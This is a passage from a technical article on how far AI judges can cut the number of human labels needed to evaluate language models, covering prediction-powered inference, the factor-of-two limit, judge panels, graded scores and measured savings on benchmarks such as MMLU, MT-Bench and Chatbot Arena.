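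On questions with two possible answers, the judge's own accuracy would also be 81%. A judge that is clearly worse than the model at answering could then save 71% of the labels. But its confident rejections would have to be almost always correct, which is difficult for a weaker judge.

### The extension theorem

Soft agreement, SO, extends the agreement rate to probabilities. It is the average probability that the verdict gives to the actual true score:

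SO = average of s × s̃ + (1 − s)(1 − s̃)

If a judge gives an answer a 95% probability of being right, the verdict adds 0.95 to the sum if the answer is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. For pass/fail verdicts, SO equals AG.

The soft agreement of raw verdicts can be misleading. Suppose a lenient judge gives every right answer 90% and every wrong answer 60%. If the model is 90% accurate, soft agreement is only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85%. But the verdicts separate right from wrong perfectly, so with unlimited verdicts the evaluator would need only enough labels to learn what the two numbers mean. Dorner and colleagues therefore apply soft agreement to the recalibrated verdict. Their theorem is:

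If SO(R) ≤ b, then τ ≤ 2 for tuned PPI.

The proof uses the same groups as before, with one group for each possible verdict. In a group where a share R of the answers is right, the recalibrated verdict gives probability R to the right answers and 1 − R to the wrong ones. The group's soft agreement is therefore

R² + (1 − R)² = 1 − 2R(1 − R)

R(1 − R) is the variance of the true score in that group. Averaging over all groups gives

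variance within the groups = (1 − SO(R))/2

If SO(R) is at most b, this variance is at least (1 − b)/2, the same bound the counting proof established for pass/fail verdicts. Dividing b(1 − b) by this bound gives τ ≤ 2b for an estimator that uses R.

Tuned PPI cannot do better than that. The variance it leaves is the average squared error of the best linear prediction of the true score from the verdict, and no prediction from the verdict, linear or not, has a smaller average squared error than R.

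The theorem requires no lower limit on soft agreement, because R² + (1 − R)² is never below 1/2. For the same reason, it does not apply to models that are wrong more often than right, since SO(R) cannot be at most b if b is below 1/2.

Dorner and colleagues also cover judges that do better than the condition allows. With a soft error ratio ε = (1 − SO(R))/(1 − b), their bound is again 2/ε, and keeping b in the formula gives 2b/ε. In the example, SO(R) is 94.8%, so ε is 0.516 and 2b/ε is 3.49.

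That is the exact value of τ in the table, because τ always equals 2b/ε for an estimator that uses R directly when verdicts are unlimited. The condition SO(R) ≤ b is then equivalent to τ ≤ 2b, so the theorem is useful only if an evaluator has some other reason to believe the condition. For pass/fail verdicts, Dorner and colleagues provided one by proving that 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b guarantees SO(R) ≤ b.

For probabilities, a similar guarantee holds if no way of turning the judge's probabilities into passes and fails agrees with the truth more often than the program that passes everything. R must then be at least 1/2 in every group, since failing a group with a lower R would increase agreement, and the counting proof gives τ ≤ 2b. The judge in the example violates this condition, because failing only the 80 answers rated at 5% would agree with the truth on 97.2% of answers, compared with 90% for passing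 everything.

### Which estimators the limit covers

The original theorem covers every unbiased estimator, but Dorner and colleagues proved the extension only for tuned PPI. They considered a proof for all unbiased estimators extremely difficult when the verdict can be any number from 0 to 1. Pass/fail verdicts involve only three unknowns, b, p and q, but with probabilities the unknowns are curves that describe how often the judge gives each probability and how often it is right when it does. The researchers chose tuned PPI because it is optimal for pass/fail verdicts.

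The difficulty disappears if the judge reports probabilities to the nearest percent, because there are then at most 101 groups and the change of variables used earlier for two groups still works. With unlimited verdicts, the Cramér–Rao bound is again the variance within the groups divided by n, so no unbiased estimator can exceed τ = 2b/ε. For verdicts that vary continuously, the efficiency theory used by Chen and colleagues gives the same limit in large samples.

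Reaching this limit is harder than with pass/fail verdicts, because a few hundred labels are too few to estimate 101 separate shares accurately. The evaluator has to assume something about how R changes with the verdict. One option is isotonic regression, which fits the closest curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used it to predict the scores of a more expensive model, GPT-5, from an AI judge's scores, and treated GPT-5's scores as the truth. With GPT-5 scores for 5% of the data, they ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at one fourteenth of the cost. About 90% of the remaining variance came from uncertainty about the curve.

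The fourteenfold reduction is not a value of τ, because Landesberg and Narayan fitted the curve on one system and reused it for others instead of collecting a full set of labels for each. A reused curve does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, since R can differ between systems. A check with a few labels per system showed that the curve worked for three other systems but failed badly for one that they had instructed to be unhelpful.

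### Several judges

An evaluator can also ask several judges about each answer. Each group then contains the answers that received the same pattern of votes, such as "judges 1 and 2 pass, judge 3 fails", and R is the share of right answers in each group. The rest of the argument stays the same. With unlimited verdicts, the limit is τ ≤ 2b if no pass/fail rule based on the combined votes beats passing everything.

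This condition applies to the panel as a whole, so a panel can exceed the limit even when each judge is less accurate than the model. Suppose the model is 90% accurate and each judge correctly grades 85% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. If two such judges err independently, they agree that 9.25% of the answers are wrong, and only 22% of those are actually right. Marking an answer wrong only when both judges do gives the correct grade 95% of the time. A single judge gives τ = 1.35, while the pair gives 2.19, which is above the limit of 2.

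Adding a judge never lowers the best possible τ, because splitting groups further cannot increase the variance within them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proved this for judges with independent errors. But the guarantee assumes that the evaluator knows R for every pattern. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of replies with objectively correct choices, Li combined 38 judges with a formula that treats their errors as independent. The resulting probabilities had an average squared error of 0.229, compared with 0.148 when using only the three most accurate judges.

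### How much do extra judges add?

In May 2026 Kohli also measured how much the same nine models add to one another as a panel of judges. The main test used 1,000 items from MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority vote of 100 people served as the truth. The judges' errors had an average correlation, φ, of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

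effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

For k = 9 judges, this gives 2.18 effective votes on MNLI. Five judges provided 1.96, and at this correlation no panel, however large, could exceed about 2.6. Two other language-inference datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48, and the preference benchmark RewardBench gave 1.99. Changing the prompt wording or label order made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94.

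In September 2026 Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the measurement to 32 judges on the same three language-inference datasets. The formula gave 1.97 to 2.23 votes, so the much larger panel had no more effective votes than Kohli's. They also used two other measures, which compare the panel with randomly chosen human annotators:

| Measure | Question it answers | Result for 32 judges |
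|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | How correlated are the judges' errors against the majority label? | 1.97–2.23 |
| Distributional-error size | How many people would match the full spread of human opinion equally well? | 2.30–3.75 |
| Spectral size | How many people would differ from that spread in equally varied ways? | 4.24–6.50 |

The results differ because the measures treat errors differently. Suppose 60% of people choose the first label, 30% the second and 10% the third. A judge that chooses the second label and one that chooses the third are equally wrong when scored against the majority label, but they depart from human opinion in different directions. The spectral size counts these directions. It doesn't measure how large the errors are or whether they cancel when the evaluator averages the votes, so a panel with varied errors can still describe human opinion poorly.

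None of these figures is a value of τ, and Li and colleagues distinguish them from savings in human labels. Effective votes depend only on how correlated the judges' errors are, so two independent judges always count as two effective votes, however often they err. For a model that is 90% accurate, two independent judges give τ = 2.19 if each is correct on 85% of both right and wrong answers, but only 1.03 if each is correct on 60%.

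Correlation still strongly affects τ. The next table compares independent errors with errors correlated at 0.39, again for judges that are correct 85% of the time. In the model behind it, each answer has its own difficulty, drawn from a beta distribution, and the judges err independently once the difficulty is fixed.

| Judges | τ, independent errors | τ, error correlation 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
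| 2 | 2.19 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 3.12 | 1.77 |
| 9 | 32 | 2.22 |

Nine judges would save 97% of the labels if they were independent, but only 55% with Kohli's correlation, about the same as two independent judges. Under this model, even an unlimited panel would stay below τ = 3. Real judges may not fit the model, but the gap between the columns is so large that an evaluator should not rely on a panel without measuring its errors.

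The accuracy of the majority vote is also a poor guide to label savings. On MNLI, the majority vote of Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. But on the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, the majority was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% on the other items. An estimator can exploit this difference if it uses the pattern of votes rather than only the majority.

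Choosing judges that differ from one another can also help. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. This raised the spectral size by 25% to 56% and slightly improved the majority vote. The judges they added ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. The ones they removed ranked between 1st and 6th but largely duplicated one another.

### Combining judges with weights

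The simplest way to use a panel is to give each judge its own weight in tuned PPI. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended this to judges with different prices. Their method sets the weights and how often to query each judge or combination of judges within a budget. They proved that if the covariances between the scores are known, no other method has a smaller worst-case error over all distributions with those covariances.

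One test of the method used 250 human labels to estimate how often people preferred Claude 2.1 to GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. The method relied mostly on Flash when the budget for verdicts was small, and on both judges when it was large. Using Pro alone was never the best choice, because its verdicts were no more correlated with the human votes than Flash's. The method had a lower error than every alternative at every budget.

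That guarantee concerns the worst case, and an evaluator can sometimes do better by treating each pattern of votes as its own group. For the two independent judges in the example, the share of right answers is 99.7% if both pass, 90% if they disagree and 22% if both fail, so the second fail lowers the share far more than the first. A weighted sum can't reflect this, because it gives each judge's fail the same effect however the other judge votes. Tuned PPI with a weight for each judge therefore reaches only τ = 1.69, while grouping by vote pattern exceeds the limit of two. But nine judges can produce 512 patterns, far too many to estimate separately from a few hundred labels.

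### Using the prompt as well

Chen and colleagues point out that the evaluator can also use the prompt. R then becomes the probability that an answer is right given both the verdict and the prompt. This helps if a judge is reliable in one subject and unreliable in another, because the same verdict should then count for more in the first subject. They give the formula for the efficient estimator but leave its development to future work.

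The limit is the same as for panels, but the prompt changes what the condition means. If the ground truth is an answer key, the prompt and the model's answer together determine the true score. Someone who understood the subject perfectly would need no labels, so in principle R is always 0 or 1 and there is no limit. In practice, the evaluator has to learn how prompts and verdicts relate to the truth, and the limit depends on the best prediction that can be learned from the available labels. This is why the original theorem assumes that the evaluator doesn't model the prompt.

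### Graded ground truth

Many evaluations use a rating from 1 to 5 or a percentage of the available marks instead of right and wrong. The quantity to estimate is then the model's average score. Tuned PPI works as before, and so does the division of the variance into a part between groups and a part within them. With unlimited verdicts, the general limit is

τ = Var(s) / (average variance of s among answers with the same verdict)

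The comparison between judge and model does not carry over to graded scores. A model's average rating of 3.2 out of 5 and a judge's agreement rate of 60% are not on the same scale, and the agreement rate is the same whether the judge misses by one point or by four.

Suppose the true ratings are spread evenly over 1 to 5, so that their variance is 2. A judge gives the exact rating 60% of the time, one point too many 20% of the time and one point too few 20% of the time, so its own scale runs from 0 to 6. Its verdicts leave the following variance:

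| Verdict | Share of answers | Variance of the true rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 6 | 8% | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 32% | 0.19 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 60% | 0.40 |

The average is 0.30, so τ can reach 2/0.30 = 6.7, which saves 85% of the labels. Tuned PPI reaches 6.0, slightly less, because the relation between verdict and true rating flattens at the ends of the scale. For example, a verdict of 6 can only come from a true rating of 5.

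If another judge also gives the exact rating 60% of the time but otherwise picks one of the other four ratings at random, the highest possible τ is only 1.33. This judge saves at most 25% of the labels, compared with 85% for the first judge, even though both give the exact rating equally often.

Tuned PPI can fall much further short if the relation between verdict and truth is strongly curved. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts answers into three equally common categories, 1, 2 and 3, while the true score varies continuously around a different average in each. In one version these averages were 1, 2 and 3, which lie on a straight line. In the most extreme version they were 1, 2 and 9. The true scores had a standard deviation of 1 within every category. With unlimited verdicts, the formulas give these values of τ:

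| Method | Averages 1, 2 and 3 | Averages 1, 2 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original PPI | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Tuned PPI | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Separate average for each category | 1.7 | 13.7 |

In their simulations, with 2,000 answers, 5% to 20% of them labeled, the methods had equally wide confidence intervals in the straight-line case. As the third average rose, methods that allowed a curve came to have the narrowest intervals. All these methods remained valid, so a poor choice of curve meant more labels were needed but did not make the estimate misleading.

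A literature search in December 2026 found no published theorem that extends the factor of two to graded scores or outcomes with several categories. The most natural graded version is false. With right-or-wrong scores, 1 − SO(R) is the average distance between the recalibrated verdict and the true score, and 1 − b is the average points the model loses per answer. The condition SO(R) ≤ b therefore means that the judge's average error is at least as large as the model's average loss. The same condition can be stated for graded scores, but there it does not imply τ ≤ 2.

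Suppose a model writes 1,000 essays marked out of 100. Of these, 735 score 100, 245 score 80, and 20 are blank and score 0. The judge can recognise the blank essays but cannot tell the others apart, so its best prediction is 0 for a blank essay and 95 for any other. On average, these predictions are off by 7.35 points, while the model loses only 6.9 points. Yet τ is 3.4, because the blank essays account for most of the variance and the judge identifies all of them.

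The factor-of-two theorem covers graded scores if evaluators turn them into a yes-or-no question, such as whether experts rate a reply 4 or higher. The share of replies that meet this threshold is an ordinary accuracy, and the judge's 1-to-5 rating is a verdict that sorts replies into five groups. The theorem also covers comparisons that can end in a win, a tie or a loss, as long as the evaluator estimates the share of each outcome separately. It does not apply when a tie counts as half a win, because the result is then a graded score.

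## How large are the savings measured on real benchmarks?

Nearly all published measurements of the sample efficiency factor τ are below 2. But the theorem does not explain most of these low values, because its condition, 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b, does not hold in those cases. On multiple-choice exams, τ is probably low mainly because judges give many of the same wrong answers as the models they mark. On human preferences, it is low because judges disagree with the voters too often.

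### The original experiments

Dorner and colleagues measured τ on three benchmarks in 2024. They used answers whose true scores they already had, rather than running evaluations with only a few labels. They computed the correlation ρ between true scores and verdicts over the whole set and converted it into the highest possible τ, 1/(1 − ρ²). Their figures are slightly optimistic because this formula assumes unlimited verdicts and the best weight λ.

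For MMLU, the researchers mainly used the answers of the ten best models on the HELM leaderboard in July 2024. HELM did not yet have results for Llama 3.1 405B, so they ran that model themselves. They combined all 57 subjects into one test set and had several models act as judge, each grading the other models against its own answers. τ stayed below 2, often far below, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

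Only some of these values follow from the theorem. Its condition failed by a wide margin for Llama 2 7B, so a τ above 2 there does not contradict the theorem. The condition also failed when GPT-4 (84% accurate on MMLU) judged Llama 3 70B (79%), but τ was still below 2. Even for models that scored a few points higher than their judge, the condition may have failed narrowly, because on four-option questions the agreement rate is higher than the judge's accuracy.

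Two hypothetical judge-model pairs with similar accuracies illustrate what probably happened. In both pairs, when the judge and model are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, the average that Kim and colleagues found on these questions.

| | Model is stronger | Judge is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Model accuracy (b) | 87% | 79% |
| Questions both get wrong | 9% | 12% |
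| Agreement rate (AG) | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Highest possible τ for this b and AG | 1.78 | 2.27 |
| τ | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| τ if they never chose the same wrong option | 2.49 | 4.94 |

In the left column, AG exceeds b by 0.6 points, so the theorem does not apply, but the exact limit is still below 2. In the right column, the limit would allow more than 2, but the shared wrong answers reduce τ to 1.72. Without shared wrong answers, both pairs would be well above 2.

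A judge with a low τ can still rank models well. In a simulation on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used a judge that gave the right answer to 60% of the questions and a random wrong answer to the rest. Its raw verdicts ranked the models almost perfectly because its errors were unrelated to theirs. For a model that is 84% accurate, such a judge has a true positive rate of 60% and a true negative rate of 87%, which gives a τ of only 1.13. However, an evaluator could rely on the judge's ranking only if they knew its errors were random, and real judges do not make errors at random.

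The second benchmark was MT-Bench, where experts compared the replies of six chatbots in pairs. Dorner and colleagues took the experts' majority vote as the truth and GPT-4's choice as the judge's verdict. They dropped every comparison that the experts or GPT-4 had called a tie, and used only the first of the two replies in each conversation. τ stayed below 2 for all six models, though it came close for some.

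The theorem can explain few of these values. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate, weighted by the number of comparisons, is 50%. AI judges and experts agree about 85% of the time, so the theorem's condition holds only for a model that wins at least 85% of its comparisons. The mirrored version of the limit covers a model that loses at least 85%. For a model that wins half its comparisons, 85% agreement gives a τ of 1.96 if the judge's errors split evenly between false passes and false fails. Values just under 2 are therefore roughly what the agreement rate alone would produce.

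On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judges were the three best models on a HELM leaderboard that did not yet include GPT-4. The value of τ was below 2 for all pairs, including the one in which the strongest model, Palmyra-x, judged the weakest, Llama 2 7B. The published theorem predicts this result where a weaker model judged a stronger one, but not for that pair.

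### Probabilities and single subjects

Dorner and colleagues also measured τ on MMLU with probabilities as verdicts. Each verdict was the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to the evaluated model's answer. They rescaled the probabilities of options A, B, C and D to add up to 1 and computed τ for tuned PPI with unlimited verdicts.

Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass/fail verdicts raised τ for every model evaluated. τ remained below 2 for Claude 3.5, which is more accurate than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which are slightly less accurate. For Llama 3 70B, which is about 5 points less accurate than the judge, τ rose from below 2 to slightly above it.

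If the condition for probabilities, SO(R) ≤ b, holds, τ is at most 2. The measured τ for Llama 3 70B is above 2, so if that measurement is right, the condition must have failed for that model. The other models have τ below 2, but the condition may or may not have held for them, because τ can also be below 2 when it fails.

A judge that is weaker overall may still be stronger in particular subjects, where it could save more than half the labels. This matters to evaluators who sample each subject separately. Dorner and colleagues therefore computed τ for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with pass/fail verdicts:

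| Judge | Evaluated model | More accurate overall | Subjects with τ above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude | Model | 0 of 57 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | Model | 0 of 57 |
| Claude | GPT-4 | Judge | 6 of 57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | Judge | 1 of 57 |

When GPT-4 was the judge, τ was higher in most subjects than on the whole exam, but never above 2. The seven cases where τ exceeded 2 all involved other judges that were more accurate overall than the model being evaluated, so they don't conflict with the theorem.

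The values for single subjects are rough. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, an average of about 250 per subject. A model that is 85% accurate gets fewer than 40 of 250 wrong, and τ depends heavily on how the judge marks these few answers. Some of the seven exceptions may be due to chance, and some subjects with a measured τ just below 2 may have a true τ above 2.

### Studies before the theorem

In 2018, Arun Chaganty, Stephen Mussman and Percy Liang had already found low values with a method that is essentially tuned PPI, using the automatic metrics of the time. Two well-known metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, score a text by its overlap with a reference text. Dorner and colleagues report that the method made human labels only about 10% more efficient, a τ of about 1.1. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between metric and human judgement.

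Language models were better judges than these metrics. Dorner and colleagues also reviewed the studies that had applied PPI to language-model judges by 2024. The gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and was always below 100%, so τ was rarely above 1.5 and never reached 2. These studies were not designed to test judges on models at least as accurate as themselves, and some dealt with human preferences, where that condition rarely holds. Their results therefore show how well the judges of that time correlated with people, but do not test the theorem.

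### Votes on chatbot replies

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated how often people prefer one model's replies to another's. They used control variates, an older simulation technique equivalent to tuned PPI. The judges ranged from GPT-4 down to a reward model with 2 billion parameters. Reward models are trained to score replies by how much people would like them.

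At best, judges saved 12.2% of the human labels without further training (τ = 1.14) and 24.8% after further training on people's votes about other models (τ = 1.33). The experiments also support the way Dorner and colleagues measured τ, because Zhou and colleagues found that the saving predicted from ρ² matched the actual fall in variance.

These values are low because the correlations were low, not because of the theorem. A tie counted as half a win, which makes the true score graded, and win rates near 50% would fall outside the theorem's condition even without ties. Leaving ties aside, a judge whose errors split evenly would need only 67% agreement at a 50% win rate to save 12.2%, and 75% to save 24.8%. Both are below the 83% agreement required for any saving above half.

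More recent evidence comes from the Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues used to estimate the error rates of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. There were between 414 and 494 votes on Claude Opus 4 against each of three opponents. Together with Claude's win rates, the error rates imply the following values of τ for unlimited verdicts:

| Claude Opus 4's opponent | Claude's win rate | Judge | Agreement rate | Implied τ |
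|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3% | GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3% | GPT-5.2 | 57% | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | GPT-5.2 | 73% | 1.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.1% | GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.1% | GPT-5.2 | 56% | 1.02 |

The agreement rate is above the win rate in all six rows, so the theorem's condition is never met. The mirrored version of the condition, which applies when the win rate is below 50%, is not met either. Agreement rates of 56% to 73% are enough to explain the small savings.

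The individual values are very uncertain because each pair of error rates comes from a random tenth of the votes (41 to 49). In the first row, given the sampling error in the two rates, τ could be anywhere from about 1.03 to 1.9. The table therefore cannot show whether GPT-5.2 is a better judge than GPT-4o-mini. It is stronger evidence that savings were small overall, since all six estimates are below 1.3.

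The confidence intervals provide no evidence of larger savings. Chen and colleagues found that 90% intervals from tuned PPI had an average width between 0.27 and 0.30 over 1,000 random choices of the labelled tenth. The textbook formula for 41 to 49 labels without a judge gives widths of 0.23 to 0.26. The wider intervals with a judge are odd, since estimating the weight should add only a few percent to the variance. The two sets of intervals may not be fully comparable.

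These results probably differ from those on MT-Bench, where τ came close to 2, partly because the true labels were defined differently. An Arena label is one user's vote, which depends partly on taste and mood that no judge can predict. The MT-Bench labels were majority votes of experts, without ties. MT-Bench also compared strong models with weak ones, which makes many comparisons easy to judge, whereas Claude Opus 4 was nearly even with its three opponents.

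Better instructions for the judge have not closed the gap. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested nine ways of reducing judges' biases on five models, using MT-Bench and two other sets of comparisons. The best combination used Gemini 2.5 Flash and reached 71.0% agreement, compared with 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. On comparisons with only two outcomes and a 50% win rate, 71% agreement would limit τ to 1.36.

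That limit may not apply here, because the comparisons seem to have had a third outcome, probably a tie. Soumik also reports Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best combination had a κ of 0.549, which implies that chance would produce about 36% agreement. Chance would produce 50% agreement with two equally common outcomes and 33% with three. If the evaluator only wanted to know how often a model wins outright, agreement could be higher than 71%.

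### Search results and essays

Savings have been somewhat larger in two recent studies with graded scores, which the theorem does not cover. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) evaluated a product search engine on the public benchmark ESCI. The score for each search was the share of relevant products among the top four results. People labelled 30 searches, and a language model judged 60,000.

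| Labels and verdicts | Standard error (points) | τ | Labels that would be as precise alone | Cost of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels alone | 4.45 | 1.00 | 30 | none |
| With Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | 1.33 | 40 | $79 |
| With Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | 1.62 | 48 | $946 |

Each value of τ is the square of the ratio of the standard errors. These errors measure how much the estimates varied with only 30 labels, so they should already include the extra variation from estimating the weight.

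This study also reports the cost of the verdicts, which τ does not include. Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts were worth about 18 extra labelled searches, at a cost of roughly $50 per extra search. Paying people to label more searches could be cheaper. But Divekar found that 3,000 verdicts gave nearly the same precision as 60,000. If the cost falls in proportion, the equivalent of one extra labelled search costs about $2.60 with Sonnet and 40 cents with Haiku. Precision levelled off at 100 verdicts per label, which matches the formula for τ. By that formula, the loss from stopping there is less than 1% for a judge like Sonnet.

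*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) introduces evalstats, a free software package that corrects common statistical tests for judge bias. Arawjo looked at small studies more generally by simulating studies with 1,000 judged items. The simulations compared the corrected tests with tests on human labels alone to find how many labels would give the same statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference).

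At a squared correlation (ρ²) of 0.4, the judge multiplied the effective number of human labels by 1.57 on average and by at least 1.36. The limiting formula, 1/(1 − ρ²), gives 1.67. At a ρ² of 0.2, the gain in the least favourable setting was only 6%. Arawjo therefore recommends a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4, which should give about a 1.5-fold gain, and advises against one below 0.2. For yes-or-no scores, these thresholds correspond to κ of roughly 0.6 and 0.4.

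Few judges that meet the theorem's condition would reach the recommended squared correlation of 0.4. Their squared correlation is at most 1 − 1/(2b), which reaches 0.4 only if the model's accuracy b is at least 83%. If the model's accuracy is between 50% and 83%, a judge with 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b always falls short.

Arawjo also applied the package to 860 essays by students learning English in the United States. Trained raters had scored all of them from 1 to 5. Six inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also scored them, and Arawjo averaged the models' scores. Arawjo then tested whether essay quality differed between four topics, using human ratings for only 30 essays on each.

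The squared correlation was 0.42, which gave the 30 human ratings per topic an effective sample size of 47, a τ of about 1.6. With unlimited essays, τ would have been 1.7 and the effective sample size 52, but each topic had only about 215 essays. The figure of 47 was calculated from the measured correlation, not from an observed fall in error. The theorem doesn't apply to this result because the scores are graded, the test compares ranks, and people wrote the essays, so there is no model accuracy to compare with the judges' accuracy.

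The correction mattered more than the saving in this case. The judges agreed well with the raters by the usual standards, but a test on the judges' raw scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The corrected test showed no significant difference (p = 0.31), and neither did a test on the human scores for all 860 essays (p = 0.47).

### Measurements from late 2026

In the latest relevant study, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (November 2026), Sargent, Sun and colleagues combined AI verdicts with human votes on a platform that keeps deciding which models to compare next. They illustrate the uncertainty that remains on such platforms with Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, where the votes were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model.

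Sargent and colleagues' method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% in experiments with synthetic data. Some of that saving came from choosing cheaper pairs of models to compare, so it can't be converted directly into τ. If every vote cost the same and the whole reduction came from needing fewer votes, τ would be 2.1. Even then, the theorem would not apply, because it assumes that the evaluator picks answers to label at random from one population. On real prompts, replies and judge scores, the method gave more precise rankings than human votes alone.

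We searched the literature in December 2026 and found no published value of τ for the leading models of late 2026, either as judges or as the models being evaluated. The newest judge for which we could derive τ is GPT-5.2, using the Chatbot Arena data that Chen and colleagues published in January. Newer judges may well agree with experts more often. On exams, though, the models they mark have also improved, so a judge must make fewer errors than before to save the same share of labels.

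## What would have to change to save more than half the labels?

The limit applies when the judge is no more accurate than the model and the evaluator picks answers to label at random, knows nothing in advance about the judge's errors, requires an unbiased estimate and wants the accuracy of a single model. Dropping any one of these conditions can allow larger savings. Using a better judge or choosing better answers to label carries little risk, because the estimate stays unbiased even if these changes save no labels. Making assumptions about the judge's errors can save far more, but the estimate will be wrong if the assumptions are wrong.

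### A judge that makes fewer errors than the model

Dorner and colleagues expect savings above a factor of two where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Programming is a likely case, since running a program on test cases is easier than writing it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and expert reviewers would accept 700 of them. A judge that runs tests passes 99% of the right programs and fails 90% of the wrong ones:

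| | Right | Wrong | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 693 | 30 | 28.8 |
| Judge fails | 7 | 270 | 6.8 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 35.6 |

Without the judge the variance would be 210, so τ is 5.9 and the evaluator saves 83% of the labels. If the tests miss most bugs, τ drops towards 1, but tuned PPI still gives an unbiased estimate.

The advantage shrinks as the model improves, even if the judge's error rates stay the same:

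| Model accuracy | Agreement rate | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96.3% | 5.9 |
| 95% | 98.6% | 3.7 |
| 99% | 98.9% | 1.7 |

In the last row the agreement rate is below the model's accuracy, so the factor-of-two limit applies again.

Reference answers also make judging easier, but they take expert time too, and the judge needs one for every question it marks, including those without labels. The evaluator can reuse them for every later model, though, so they are better suited to a benchmark that will test many models than to a set of prompts for a single evaluation.

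### Labelling where the judge is least informative

The theorem assumes that the evaluator ignores the verdicts when choosing which answers to label. In stratified sampling, the evaluator first sorts the answers into groups (strata), then labels a fixed number from each and weights each group's average by its share of all answers. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator divides the labels among the groups, as long as every group gets some.

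If the groups are "passed" and "failed" and each gets labels in proportion to its size, the saving is the same as with tuned PPI and unlimited verdicts. To save more, the evaluator has to label more heavily where right and wrong answers are most mixed. The best rule, Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its true scores. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies this rule to language models. If x and y are the right and wrong answers in a group, as shares of all answers, the product equals √(xy), and the variance of the estimate is

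(sum of √(xy) over the groups)² / n

The next table applies this to judges from earlier examples. All of them meet the theorem's condition, 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b.

| Judge | τ, random labels | τ, best allocation | Share of labels spent on failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false passes, 100 false fails | 1.80 | 9.00 | 100% |
| 10 false passes, 90 false fails | 1.64 | 2.78 | 50% |
| Running example (p = 0.9, q = 0.7) | 1.32 | 1.63 | 34% |
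| 50 false passes, 50 false fails | 1.25 | 1.37 | 20% |
| Judge of feedback on programs (p = 0.96, q = 0.25) | 1.06 | 1.11 | 11% |

So an evaluator who uses the verdicts to choose which answers to label can save more than half the labels. In the top row, every answer the judge passes is right, so the evaluator can use all the labels on the 20% of answers the judge fails. But the saving depends heavily on the judge catching wrong answers. If it misses just 10 of the 100, τ drops from 9 to 2.8, and real judges often miss far more.

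The evaluator also has to guess in advance where the labels will vary. In the running example, someone who believed that nearly all passed answers were right might use 90% of the labels on failed ones. The estimate would still be unbiased, but τ would be 0.36, which is much worse than ignoring the judge.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (October 2026), Liu, Zou and colleagues tested these choices on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems, where people had checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. They already had all the human labels, so they could give each method some of them and compare its estimate with the result from the full set. In the main tests, each method received labels for a quarter of the answers.

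After the answers were sorted into ten groups by the judge's score and each group was labelled in proportion to its size, adding the best fixed PPI-style correction lowered the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. This fits the theory, since grouping and correction use much of the same information. Labelling some groups more heavily than others gave larger gains on some datasets but increased the error on others, because people had disagreed with the judge about answers it scored confidently.

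An evaluator can also spend part of the budget on a pilot sample to learn where the labels vary. A cautious version of this method beat allocation by judge scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight tests on preferences. Its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time on the 19 systems. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the simple proportional design.

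### Subjects where the judge is stronger

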